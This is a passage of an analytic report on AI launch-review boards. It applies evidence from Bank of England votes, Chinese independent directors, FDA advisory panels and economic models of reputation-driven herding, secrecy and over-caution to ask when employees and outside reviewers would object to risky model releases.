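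Across those four meetings, insiders dissented in seven of their 20 votes and outsiders in eight of their 16. The meetings were unusually divided, so these are not typical rates. Still, executives were willing to oppose their own governor in public, often alongside outsiders. The new practice of attributing reasons to named members can't explain all of this, because Pill and Lombardelli dissented before it began.

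### How many launch votes a study would need

Suppose a researcher persuaded AI developers to share their launch votes and wanted to detect a gap as large as the Bank's, 8.6% against 21.9%. The usual standard is a 5% risk of finding a difference where none exists and an 80% chance of finding a real one. If *p₁* and *p₂* are the two dissent rates and *p̄* is their average, the number of votes needed from each group is

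n = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))]² ÷ (*p₂* − *p₁*)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% significance level and 80% power. With the Bank's rates, the top of the fraction is about 2.01 and the bottom about 0.0177, which gives roughly 115 votes per group. Detecting a smaller gap, such as 8.6% versus 15%, would take about 400 votes per group.

The formula assumes that votes are independent, but those at the Bank clearly were not. Harris and Spencer estimated that dissenting at one meeting raised the chance of the same kind of dissent at the next by 26 to 39 percentage points. For the same reason, a researcher learns less from the second losing vote by Breeden, Ramsden, Dhingra and Taylor than from four new dissenters.

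A standard correction multiplies the required sample by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of votes per person and *ρ* measures how much one person's votes resemble each other, from 0 (no more than they resemble other people's) to 1 (identical). Harris and Spencer's individual counts imply a *ρ* of roughly 0.03 for internal members and 0.09 for external ones. If *ρ* is 0.05 and each reviewer casts 20 votes, the required sample almost doubles, to about 224 votes per group, which would take 12 employees and 12 outsiders.

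Waiting for a small board to hold more votes does not solve the problem. At a *ρ* of 0.05, one person's votes can never be equivalent to more than 20 independent votes, however many launches that person reviews. Four outsiders therefore provide the equivalent of at most 80 independent votes, short of the 115 needed. Even a complete voting record from OpenAI's four-member committee of 2024 could not have met the standard, however many years it covered. The researcher would have to combine votes from several developers' boards or wait for new members to join.

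Votes also cluster by launch. If employees tend to vote as a bloc, their five votes against one alarming model provide much less information than five separate objections. A single launch is almost useless for comparing employees with outsiders. Harris and Spencer tested each Bank of England meeting separately and found that, with only six to nine voters, the tests would usually have missed even a very large difference between the groups.

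### Why launches are harder than interest rates

The sample size is reliable only if AI reviewers behave like central bankers, which is a guess. During the period these studies cover, the committee voted every month on much the same question. A member who lost in March could make the argument again in April with new data. If the committee had cut too far, it could easily raise the rate again, although some of the harm would last. An AI developer can't easily reverse the release of a downloadable model such as gpt-oss, so a reviewer may get only one chance to object to it.

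Money is probably the bigger difference. The Bank earns no revenue from cutting interest rates, and its executives hold no shares that would lose value if the committee waited another month. An employee who opposes a launch at an AI developer may delay a colleague's product and may also put unvested shares at risk, whereas Pill does neither when he opposes the governor. On that ground alone, one would expect the developer's employees to dissent less often than the Bank's executives do when they have the same doubts.

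## Votes of company directors and drug advisory panels

Launch reviewers at AI developers assess plans meant to make their company money, as company directors do, and products that can injure people, as drug advisers do. American drug panels vote in public, but few countries publish directors' votes, so most of the evidence on directors comes from China.

### China's record of directors' votes

Independent directors hold at least a third of the board seats at companies listed in China. They have no significant business ties to the company and may serve up to two consecutive three-year terms. Managers or large shareholders often nominate them. Since 2004 the market regulator has required companies to disclose in their annual reports any independent director's vote against a proposal, or any abstention. In December 2004 the stock exchanges began requiring companies to disclose the vote totals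 on important business decisions too, according to *Risk Perceptions, Board Networks, and Directors' Monitoring* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Researchers can therefore count the proposals that passed unanimously as well as the disputed ones.

Public dissent by directors is very rare. In *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that directors dissented on only 0.27% of 878,193 proposals between 2004 and 2019. A company that must publish dissenting votes has a good reason to settle disputes before the vote. For this reason, Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, suspected that dissent is at least as common elsewhere as it is in China.

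For *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016), Jiang, Wan and Zhao collected 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director voted against or abstained. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs "yes" votes from a majority. About 6% of independent directors dissented at least once in those years, usually alone, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed.

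Comparing dissenters with all other directors would be misleading, because some companies put worse proposals to their boards. Jiang and colleagues therefore compared directors who voted on the same proposal. In simplified form, their model is

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = *αₖ* + *βx*

Here *p* is the probability that a director dissents on proposal *k*, *x* is a characteristic of the director, such as age, and *β* measures how strongly that characteristic is related to dissent. The term *αₖ* covers everything the directors have in common on proposal *k*, including how bad the proposal is. It cancels out in a comparison of two directors voting on the same proposal.

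The method only works for the 721 proposals on which the independent directors disagreed with one another, so it can show who dissents on a divided board but can't explain why most boards are never divided.

### Which directors speak up

On these divided proposals, independent directors dissented in about 34% of their votes. A director was 2.8 percentage points less likely to dissent than a colleague ten years younger. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to career concerns, since younger directors have more years to benefit from a good reputation.

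The age effect appeared mainly among directors who already had a reputation to protect. Among directors mentioned in major newspapers, being ten years older lowered the chance of dissent by 22.5 percentage points, from an average of 45.6%. Age made almost no difference among directors with no seats on other boards.

Lawyers were the most likely to dissent, perhaps because they understood the legal risks best. Chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely. Directors also dissented less if they had a personal connection to the company's leaders, such as a shared home town or former employer. The result for lawyers is less certain than the others because Ma and Khanna (2013) did not find significantly more dissent among lawyers in their own Chinese sample.

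The two-term limit let Jiang and colleagues test the effect of reappointment. Directors must leave after their second term, so those serving it gain little by pleasing management. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than second-term colleagues voting on the same proposal, and the gap remained after controlling for industry experience. First-term directors had some reason to be careful, since 44.6% of dissenters were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of non-dissenters.

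Across companies, however, first-term directors were, if anything, slightly more likely to dissent. Jiang and colleagues think managers bring fewer bad proposals to directors who are ready to oppose them. Product teams at an AI developer might likewise save their riskiest launches for the most agreeable reviewers. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group resemble directors who are always in their first term, because leadership decides every year whether to reappoint them.

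Ma and Khanna found a similar pattern in the timing of dissent. About 27% of it came in the 60 days before the director or the board's chair left, a period that made up only 4% of the average director's tenure. Directors therefore dissented about nine times as often in those 60 days as at other times. The published version, *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* (2015), also reports that dissent was more common after the chair who had appointed the director left. Directors may feel they owe support to the chair who appointed them.

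### What dissent does to a director's career

Jiang and colleagues found that about 10.7% of dissenting directors left the board before their term ended, compared with 7.1% of directors who had not dissented. Over the next three years, however, dissenters gained an average of 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues from the same board.

For a first-term director, these effects nearly cancel out. Dissenters are 11 percentage points less likely to be reappointed, so they lose about 0.11 of a seat on average, which is most of the 0.15 they gain elsewhere. This comparison is rough because the reappointment figures do not adjust for other differences between directors. But it suggests that a small change in what a study measures could change its finding from a reward for dissent to a penalty.

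Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, did find a penalty for dissent. They used the written opinions that independent directors must publish on certain decisions, rather than votes, and found 138 between 2005 and 2010 that gave something other than plain approval. Two years later, about 46% of the directors who gave these opinions still had their seats at the company concerned, compared with 58% of directors who had approved. The directors who gave these opinions also gained fewer new seats, an average of 0.10 compared with 0.16.

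The two studies agree about what happens to dissenting directors at the company they opposed, but disagree about whether they find new seats. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the choice of comparison group. Jiang and colleagues compared dissenters with other directors on the same board, whereas Du and colleagues compared averages for dissenters with those for directors at all kinds of companies. The companies that received critical opinions were losing money on average, and more than half changed their chief executive, so their directors might have struggled to find new seats even if they had approved everything. The comparison within boards is therefore more convincing on this question.

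Ma and Khanna reported a harsher outcome for dissenters, who were more likely to stop serving as directors altogether, with an estimated loss of more than 10% of annual income. But their finding about timing makes this hard to interpret, because if directors wait until they are about to leave before dissenting, many will leave soon afterwards however the company reacts to their vote.

Jiang and colleagues checked whether the dissenters were simply retiring. Among directors with seats on several boards, dissenters later lost an average of 0.40 seats at other companies and their colleagues lost 0.42, so the dissenters do not seem to have been giving up board work in general. However, the check covers only the dissenters who had more than one seat, about a third of the total.

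Forcing out a chief executive, a more drastic form of opposition, also appears to harm directors' careers. Board Agenda's *Sacking a CEO can harm a board director's career* (2025) describes a Swiss study of large and medium-sized US companies. Directors who took part in forcing out a chief executive were more likely to leave the market for directors, and those who stayed typically lost seats within five years, mostly at the same company. Any new seats tended to be at smaller, less prestigious firms. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley similarly lost their seats on OpenAI's board within days of voting to dismiss Sam Altman.

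The average Chinese director in Jiang and colleagues' sample earned about $6,840 a year from the board seat and had another main job, so an employee who reviews launches could probably lose more than these results show.

### The fear of approving too much

A director can also be penalised for failing to object. When Chinese regulators punished a company, they penalised about 44% of its independent directors in some way. Jiang and colleagues estimate that the chance of a penalty was about 31% for a director who had dissented on a related proposal. Regulators often treated the whole board more leniently if any member had dissented.

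Ding and colleagues (2026) tested whether fear of a penalty makes directors dissent. They studied directors who had once served on a board with someone the regulator later punished for negligence at another company. They compared these directors with unconnected directors at the same company in the same quarter. After the penalty, the connected directors became 0.46 to 0.52 percentage points more likely to dissent, nearly tripling the usual rate of 0.27%. The effect was still visible five years later.

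Some of this extra dissent could have been self-protection. A director who expects trouble can vote "no" on anything doubtful and point to the record later. Ding and colleagues argue against this explanation because even the connected directors dissented on fewer than 1% of proposals, and their companies later became less likely to receive a regulatory penalty. The directors may have stopped some bad decisions, or persuaded managers not to propose them.

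Heavier penalties can also lead directors to resign. In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, Yang studied a Chinese law that greatly raised the fines for failing to detect false financial reports. Resignations increased, especially among directors with more reputation to lose and at companies where misreporting was more likely, which most needed careful directors.

California's AI safety law penalises the developer, not the individual reviewer who approved an unsafe launch. A personal penalty might encourage more objections, but people with good reputations might refuse to review launches. Launch reviewers would also find it harder than company directors to know what counts as negligence, because false accounts break a written rule, while experts can reasonably disagree about how much testing a new model needs.

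### Questions instead of votes

Boards rarely need to vote against a chief executive to slow a plan down. For *What Do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) read the minutes of companies that the Israeli government controlled. The minutes covered 2,459 issues across 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, according to NBER's summary of the study.

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach report in their working paper that the boards disagreed with the chief executive only 3.3% of the time, but asked for more information or an update on 8% of issues. In 99% of cases, the board was given a single option, so a director who disliked the plan could not vote for a better one. In 63% of meetings, the board asked for something, took the initiative or failed to vote with the chief executive at least once. Jiang and colleagues, who cite the version published in 2013, put disagreement at about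 2% of meetings.

Zico Kolter's testimony suggests that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee works in a similar way. Requesting information is easier than objecting because the member doesn't have to accuse anyone of being wrong. It also gives management a chance to fix the problem quietly. But some requests are routine, so counting all of them as dissent would overstate the amount of dissent. A researcher would need to know whether the member would have voted for the plan without the answer.

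The Israeli boards disagreed with management far more often than the Chinese ones, perhaps partly because the Israeli directors spoke in private while the Chinese votes were public. But the companies and countries also differed in many other ways, and the Israeli rate is based on discussions recorded in minutes rather than on votes, so the two rates cannot show how much publicity discourages dissent.

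### How American drug panels work

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug. It sometimes first consults an advisory committee of outside experts, whom it chooses. The company and the agency's staff each present their analysis of the clinical trials, and members of the public can comment. The experts then vote on questions the agency has written, such as whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They now vote simultaneously rather than one after another. Agency staff make the final decision and may ignore the vote.

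The panels review only some drugs. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group, a panel met before 21% of the FDA's approvals of new drugs in 2001. The agency tends to consult panels about difficult or controversial products, so they are likely to vote "no" more often than if they reviewed everything.

The FDA usually follows the panel, but studies differ on whether it is more often stricter or more lenient when it does not. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross examined decisions from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency departed from the panel's recommendation about 22% of the time, and was stricter than the panel in about three-quarters of those cases. C. Joseph Ross Daval and colleagues found that from 2010 to 2021 the agency approved about 97% of new drugs after a favourable vote and about a third after an unfavourable one, so on those figures its departures mostly favoured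 the company.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement. The agency sometimes rejects a drug after a favourable vote, then approves it a year or two later when the company has supplied more evidence. A study of first decisions would count this as the agency being stricter than the panel, while a study of final decisions would count it as agreement. AI launches pose the same problem, since a developer may hold back a model in October and release a closely related one in November.

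The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is the best-known example of a drug the FDA approved after its advisers had criticised it. In November 2020 the FDA asked a panel whether one favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, and the eleventh was uncertain. The FDA's statistical reviewer had also argued against the drug in the published briefing papers. The FDA approved it the following June, on the grounds that it reduced a protein build-up in the brain and that this reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Three members of the panel resigned.

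As at Axon, the advisers resigned after the organisation went ahead with something they had opposed. Unlike Axon's board, the panel had objected on the public record before the decision, as had a reviewer inside the agency. Anyone could therefore see that the reviewer and the panel had reached similar conclusions from the same trials. OpenAI has published nothing comparable about a disputed launch.

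### What money from the sponsor does to votes

Many drug experts have worked for drug companies. Public Citizen cites a newspaper investigation of drug advisory panel meetings between January 1998 and June 2000, which found that at 92% of the meetings, at least one voting member had a financial conflict. At the 102 meetings about a specific product, a third of the experts had a financial conflict.

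Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (*The Milbank Quarterly*, 2014) examined almost 16,000 votes from about 380 meetings over 15 years. Members with financial ties only to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) were more likely to vote in its favour. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors showed no such bias.

The bias was largest among members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor and for no other company. Pham-Kanter estimated that their odds of voting for the sponsor were about five times as high as they would otherwise have been. If an ordinary member had a 60% chance of voting for a drug, the odds would be 60 to 40, and multiplying them by five would raise the chance to about 88%.

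Companies prefer advisers who already think well of their products, so these advisers may vote for a company's drug because they sincerely expect it to work, rather than because they were paid. The finding about competitors also fits this explanation, since an expert hired by several companies probably doesn't favor any one of them. The cause may not matter much to a developer that wants honest advice, because an adviser chosen for optimism and one influenced by fees are both less likely to object than the average expert.

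The results also depend on which ties researchers count. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found only a weak link between conflicts and votes for approval under the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Experts' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, explained votes better than money did. A blanket ban on financial ties could therefore remove some of the most demanding reviewers.

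The FDA reviews advisory committee members' disclosure forms for two kinds of conflict. *Association of Appearance of Conflicts of Interest With Voting Behavior* (Xu, Emenanjo and colleagues, 2017) separates financial conflicts that a federal statute regulates from ties that only look like a conflict. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), GAO, which audits agencies for the US Congress, wrote that the FDA should be more open about its policies for judging conflicts.

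The FDA had more than 30 advisory committees at the time of that report, in March 2026, but it had been using its drug panels less often. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs. He left the agency that November. Fewer meetings would mean fewer public votes to compare with the agency's decisions, which would make it harder to notice when the agency overrules expert opinion.

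### What carries over to AI launches

Pham-Kanter's distinction between having one client and having several is the drug finding that applies most directly to outside assessors. But working with several developers, as METR does, protects an assessor's independence only when it criticises a single company. Drug companies compete, and an adviser who works for two of them has no obvious reason to favour either product. AI developers compete too, but they may all dislike an assessor who argues that the whole industry releases models after too little testing.

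The comparison with AI developers is weaker on the panels' independence from the sponsor. A drug company can't choose the experts who vote on its product or replace them after an unfavorable vote, whereas OpenAI chooses its own advisers and assessors. Drug panels may therefore be more willing to object than advisers picked by a developer. A developer could come closer to the FDA's arrangement by letting an outside body choose the reviewers, even if the developer still paid them.

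The FDA can also refuse approval, and it doesn't earn revenue from sales of the drugs it approves. A sponsor has to take an advisory panel's "no" vote seriously, even though it isn't binding, because the agency may well agree with it. When OpenAI's advisers object to a launch, they are usually advising the company that wants to sell the product. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, but it belongs to the nonprofit that owns a large stake in the company.

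Both voting records show how outsiders respond to the people who can reappoint them, pay them or punish them. Neither compares outsiders with employees, because the Chinese data cover only independent directors and the drug panels have no company employees among their voting members. In China, part of the directors' response depended on publicity. Dissent produced a burst of news coverage and almost always led the regulator to investigate, and the company's shares fell by about 2% to 2.6% on average.

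Other companies could also see which directors had dissented and might offer them board seats. A member of OpenAI's committee who objects in a confidential meeting could annoy the same kinds of people, but future employers would not learn of the objection.

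## Models of experts who care about their reputation and career

Economists have modeled experts who help make a decision while worrying about their own standing. These models can explain why a committee looks unanimous when its members disagree, and why some members object to proposals they privately think are fine. A simpler model with invented numbers is a useful place to start because it separates what a member risks by objecting, how public the objection is, and how much it influences the decision. All three usually differ at once between employees and outsiders.

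### When a reviewer objects

Suppose a reviewer thinks a launch will cause serious harm with probability *p*. An objection has probability *q* of being pivotal, meaning that it stops a launch that would otherwise have gone ahead. Stopping a harmful launch is worth *H* to the reviewer, while stopping a safe one loses the benefit *B* that the reviewer would have gained from it. On average, the objection's effect on the decision is therefore worth *q*[*pH* − (1 − *p*)*B*] to the reviewer.

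There is also a chance *v* that people outside the board learn of the objection. The reviewer's reputation then gains *G* if the launch proves harmful and loses *L* if it proves safe. Finally, objecting has a career cost *C*, such as an annoyed manager or a missed promotion, however the launch turns out. The reviewer dissents if

*q*[*pH* − (1 − *p*)*B*] + *v*[*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*] > *C*

Moving everything that contains *p* to the left gives

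*p*[*q*(*H* + *B*) + *v*(*G* + *L*)] > *C* + *qB* + *vL*

so the reviewer objects once *p* exceeds the threshold

*p*\* = (*C* + *qB* + *vL*) ÷ (*q*(*H* + *B*) + *v*(*G* + *L*))

Let *H* = 10, *B* = 2, *G* = 4 and *L* = 1, in arbitrary units. *H* measures how much the reviewer cares about preventing the harm, which may be far less than the harm itself. With no career cost and no publicity, the threshold is *B* ÷ (*H* + *B*), or about 0.17, whatever the value of *q*. A reviewer who cared only about the consequences of the launch would start objecting at the same threshold.

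| Reviewer | *C* | *v* | *q* | *p*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee, secret vote | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Outsider, open vote | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.29 |
| Employee, open vote | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.59 |
| Employee, open vote, higher career cost | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
| Employee, secret vote, lower career cost | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| Employee, secret vote, more influence | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

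"Secret" here means that people outside the company can't see the vote. The employee's manager may find out, so the vote can still hurt the employee's career.

The employee voting in secret has nothing to gain from objecting, even when certain that the launch will cause serious harm. The outsider voting openly objects once the risk of serious harm exceeds 29%. But the formula does not include who employs the reviewer, so an employee with the same career penalty for objecting and the same publicity as the outsider would behave the same way.

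Replacing secret votes with open ones lowers the employee's threshold from 1.00 to 0.59, but only if the career penalty stays the same. If managers penalize public dissent twice as heavily as private dissent, the threshold returns to 1.00. Cutting the career penalty to 0.5, perhaps by taking reappointment out of management's hands, lowers the threshold more than open voting does, even if votes stay secret. Giving the employee's objection more weight also lowers it, even with the career penalty still at 2. Other numbers could change how these remedies rank.

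The formula leaves out the fact that nobody learns who was right when a launch is blocked. The public knows that the uneasy testers of GPT-4o had a point because OpenAI launched the update anyway. Nobody knows whether the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra were right, because the company held the model back. A reviewer can therefore gain *G* or lose *L* only if the objection fails, so *v* should be *v*(1 − *q*). This barely changes the outsider's threshold, which rises from 0.29 to 0.30, but it creates an odd incentive, because an objector's reputation benefits most when the board overrules the objection and something terrible happens.

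When observers can't check who was right, they may reward or punish dissent itself. Suppose they admire anyone who objects, so that the outsider gains 4 from a publicized objection whether or not the launch was dangerous. With a 50% chance of publicity, the expected gain is 2. Even if the launch is perfectly safe, this exceeds the combined loss of 0.9, made up of a career penalty of 0.5 and an expected loss of 0.4 from opposing a safe launch. This outsider would therefore object to every launch.

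### Copying the previous speaker

Most of the published models include only reputation and leave out the career penalty. In *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990), managers who want the labour market to think well of them may copy other managers' investments and ignore their own information. The managers decide one after another, and neither they nor the market can tell in advance who is able. Scharfstein and Stein assume that able managers tend to receive the same information, while the rest receive something closer to noise. Two managers who disagree are therefore unlikely to both be able.

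The second manager to decide can avoid that suspicion by copying the first. If the investment then fails, the market may conclude that both managers are able but were unlucky. In a review of research on herding, Devenow and Welch (1996) describe such managers as hiding in the herd.

In their comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that copying does not depend on able people receiving the same information, except in degenerate cases. Their separate model of committee debate, in *Information aggregation in debate* (2001), assumes that each expert's information is independent of the others' given the true state of affairs. The experts speak in turn and care only about appearing well informed. The market eventually learns the truth and compares it with what each expert said.

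An expert in this model reports honestly only if the listeners are fairly undecided. Suppose each reviewer's evidence is right two times in three, and the board initially thinks a launch is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The first two reviewers call it safe, which raises the board's belief that it is safe to 80%. The third reviewer has found a problem. Even with this evidence, the reviewer thinks the launch is 67% likely to be safe, so reporting the problem would probably look like a mistake. The reviewer therefore calls the launch safe, and so does every later reviewer.

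With nine such reviewers speaking in turn, the board would reach the wrong conclusion about 21% of the time. If they all wrote down their opinions before hearing anyone else's, each would report honestly, and the majority would be wrong about 14% of the time. Something similar may have happened on American drug panels when members still voted one after another. Saab's *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity* reports that panel members wanted to conform and sometimes followed earlier votes even when their own information pointed the other way.

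Written opinions do not help when everyone is confident from the start. If the board begins 90% sure that a launch is safe, a reviewer who finds a problem should still be 82% sure. The reviewer therefore expects a warning to look wrong and keeps quiet, even if nobody else has spoken. But the risk of harm has risen from 10% to 18%, and a reviewer who cared only about consequences would object once it passed 17%.

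Ottaviani and Sørensen mostly study decisions where the best choice is the one more likely to be right, so an expert who stays quiet at 82% does not worsen the committee's decision at that point. A launch board has to consider risks that are much less likely. Experts' concern for their reputation could therefore do more harm there than in the basic version of the model, because a warning can be worth acting on even when it is probably mistaken.

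### The order of speaking

Many courts and councils have heard junior members first so that senior members don't intimidate them, a custom Ottaviani and Sørensen trace back to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court. With two experts, hearing the weaker one first works at least as well as the reverse if the committee starts out undecided. If the committee already leans one way, hearing the stronger expert first can be better, because a contrary report from that expert can reopen the question, and the weaker one may then report honestly too. With four experts, going from weakest to strongest isn't always the best order, even when the committee starts out undecided.

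In their example, reviewers A, B, C and D receive correct evidence about 63%, 64%, 74% and 83% of the time. Suppose they are assessing a launch that initially seemed as likely to be dangerous as safe. A, B and C have each found evidence of danger, and D has found evidence of safety. Together, the evidence puts the odds at 5 to 3 that the launch is dangerous.

If the experts speak in order from weakest to strongest, warnings from A and B raise the odds of danger to 3 to 1. C would then warn of danger whatever C had found, so the board learns nothing from C's warning. D then reassures the board, which cuts the odds to 3 to 5, and the board launches. If D speaks before C, the board is nearly undecided when C speaks. C's warning is now informative, and the board correctly decides against the launch.

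No single rule for speaking order works for every committee. With five or more experts of similar ability, there may be no order that brings out all the information the board needs. Making one member better informed can even lead to worse decisions, because colleagues follow that member's opinion. A developer that adds a famous expert to its board might therefore learn less from the other reviewers.

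A member's known bias can sometimes restore honest debate. If the board is leaning towards a launch, a member who would rather stop it is willing to voice doubts that a neutral colleague would suppress. But the board learns nothing from the objections of a member who objects to everything. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's safety committee with publicly stated worries about losing control of AI, so he might play this role, provided his colleagues believe he would approve a launch when the evidence was good.

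Ottaviani and Sørensen also describe circumstances in which reputation encourages dissent. Suppose reviewers compete for one promotion, and everyone so far has called a launch safe. A reviewer who agrees can at best tie with the others, while one who disagrees will overtake them all if the launch goes wrong. An ambitious reviewer might therefore disagree without having found any problem. The same person would have conformed if managers had judged each reviewer separately.

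### Secret votes and open votes

Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, compares committees that publish each member's vote with committees that publish only their decision. When votes are secret, members who care about their careers lean towards whichever option the voting rule already favours. For instance, if a reform needs a supermajority, they vote against it more often than they would in public.

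The reason is easiest to see when votes are secret and approval has to be unanimous. Outsiders then know that every member voted for anything the committee approves, but they can't tell how a given member voted on anything it rejects, so a mistaken rejection does little harm to any one person's reputation. When votes are published, each member answers for their own vote. Levy (2005), in *Decision making in committees*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that publishing the votes removes the extra pull towards rejection.

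Secrecy would therefore encourage objections on a board where a launch needs four votes out of five, and discourage them on one where blocking a launch needs four. The illustration at the start of this section leaves out this difference, because secrecy there always removes a reason to object. The difference is another reason to want to see the unpublished wording of the OpenAI committee's powers, since a committee that must act to halt a launch could have a different bias from one whose approval the company needs.

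Levy concludes that a secret vote can lead to better decisions than an open one when combined with the right voting rule. A short follow-up article, *Decision–making procedures for committees of careerist experts* (Levy, 2007), discusses how decision-makers in public view may hide their private opinions and how popular sentiment can affect their votes. A reviewer whose vote will appear in the newspapers may care more about how the public feels about a launch than about the test results.

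### Why a board might hide its disagreements

OpenAI's safety committee may have good security reasons to keep its proceedings private, but its members can also have a personal interest in appearing to agree.

In the basic model in *On Committees of Experts* (Visser and Swank, 2005), two experts decide whether to approve a project that looks like a bad idea unless they learn something in its favour. Competent experts always judge the uncertain part of the project correctly, while incompetent ones do no better than chance. Neither expert knows which kind they are. They share their opinions simultaneously, so neither can copy the other, and then they vote. Outsiders see the decision but never find out whether it was right.

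Suppose each of two experts has a 50% chance of being competent. Outsiders would raise that estimate to 60% for each expert if they learned that the two had privately agreed, and lower it to 33% if they learned of a disagreement, because two competent experts never disagree. Even the expert who was right is therefore better off if outsiders don't hear about the disagreement.

The experts' concern for their reputations can also distort the decision. Suppose they approve the project only when both think well of it. Approval then shows that they agreed, which raises each expert's estimated competence to 60%. Rejection could mean that both thought the project was bad or that they disagreed, so the estimate falls to about 45%. If the two experts disagree in private, rejecting the project is better for the public, but approving it makes both look more competent. The more they care about their reputations,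 the more tempted they are to approve it.

In Visser and Swank (2007), the published version, both effects appear whether or not members can misrepresent what they know. If they can, those who care most about their reputations have the strongest incentive to exaggerate the case for the unexpected decision. Visser and Swank use this to interpret the American decision in 1961 to support the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Two CIA officials who had helped develop the plan described it too optimistically to President Kennedy's advisers, several of whom kept serious doubts to themselves. A product team presenting its own safety case could be similarly tempted to overstate it.

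For a launch board, either approval or refusal could be the unexpected decision. If everyone thinks a new model is too dangerous until reviewers show otherwise, approving it looks more impressive. If the company has already announced a release date and reviewers usually approve launches, stopping one should look more impressive, because outsiders will assume the members agreed there was a serious problem. Concern for reputation could therefore make one board too lenient and another too strict, while both keep their arguments private.

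Visser and Swank quote Frederick Schultz, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, on its interest-rate committee: "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public." Their model predicts a low rate of public dissent even when private disagreement is common.

*Committees as Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018) distinguishes a committee member's reputation among fellow members, who hear the whole discussion and judge by how it went, from the member's reputation outside, which depends on the committee's decision. In a revised version, Swank and Visser (2019) find that the wish to impress colleagues may hinder discussion when existing information favours one conclusion, whereas the wish to impress outsiders does not. Confidential meetings would therefore still leave employees under pressure to impress the colleagues in the room.

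Concern for reputation also has an advantage, because it leads members to gather more information. Committee members often prepare too little when they can rely on someone else's work, and moderate concern about looking ignorant can counteract this. A reviewer with no reputation to protect might object freely but read only half of the test results.

### Fear of approving something harmful

The reviewers in these models worry about looking incompetent, but a reviewer who helped approve a dangerous product may worry more about blame. After the blood-pressure drug Posicor was linked to more than 140 deaths, newspaper articles singled out members of the FDA's advisory panel by how they had voted, and those who had voted against the drug escaped this scrutiny.

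Midjord, Rodríguez Barraquer and Valasek (2014), in *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts*, model a committee whose members vote simultaneously and all want to approve good products and reject bad ones. If the committee approves a bad product, every member suffers, and those who voted for it suffer an extra penalty. If the committee rejects the product, nobody finds out whether it was good, so nobody is penalized for being too cautious.

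Suppose the best available evidence favours a launch but has a 5% chance of being wrong. A good launch is worth 10 to each member, a bad one is worth −10, and the extra penalty for having voted for a bad one is 1. A member's "yes" is worth 9 on average if it decides the outcome. If the launch is going ahead anyway, the vote only adds an expected penalty of about 0.05.

Suppose also that each colleague votes honestly and has an 80% chance of reading the evidence correctly, and that a simple majority decides. On a board of 11, the other ten split five to five about 2.6% of the time, which makes a "yes" vote worth about 0.24 on average, well above the 0.05. On a board of 25, the chance of a tie among the others is below 0.1% and a "yes" is worth less than 0.01. Each member would prefer the launch to go ahead on other people's votes, and if they all reason this way, they reject a launch they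 all want.

Midjord and colleagues prove that a large enough committee almost always rejects, however small the extra penalty. The result depends on there being some chance that the whole field is wrong, however much its experts know. If a very large committee could always find the truth by pooling its members' opinions, mistaken approvals would become as rare as tied votes, and a small penalty would not stop members from approving good products. AI safety testing is still young, so there is a real chance that every reviewer on a board will miss the same danger.

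The evidence from drug panels is suggestive but weak. In a simple regression, Midjord and colleagues found that each additional panel member was associated with a 1.3% lower likelihood of a vote for approval. The FDA may convene larger panels for drugs with more apparent problems, which would produce the same pattern even if panel members did not fear blame.

Blame also changes the threshold model, which assumed no penalty for silence. If a reviewer who lets a harmful launch through faces blame worth 5, that adds 5 to the bottom of the fraction, and the threshold for the outsider voting openly falls from 0.29 to 0.14. Because this is below 0.17, the outsider now objects to some launches that would be worth the risk. Fear of regulatory penalties, which made Chinese directors more willing to dissent, could lead to excessive objections in the same way.

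Sharing information before the vote does not solve the problem, because members may all agree that a launch is worthwhile and still want someone else to vote for it. Requiring unanimity helps if members also share what they know. Every "yes" is then necessary, so nobody can benefit from an approval while avoiding responsibility for it. A unanimity rule can therefore lead to more approvals of good products, even though it gives every member a veto.

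In *Voting in large committees with disesteem payoffs*, Midjord, Rodriguez Barraquer and Valasek (2017) weakened their earlier conclusion about caution by including in their model blame for voting against a product that proves beneficial. The committee may then reject too often or approve too often, depending on which kind of blame is larger. A company that blames reviewers for lost sales could offset or outweigh their fear of being blamed for harm.

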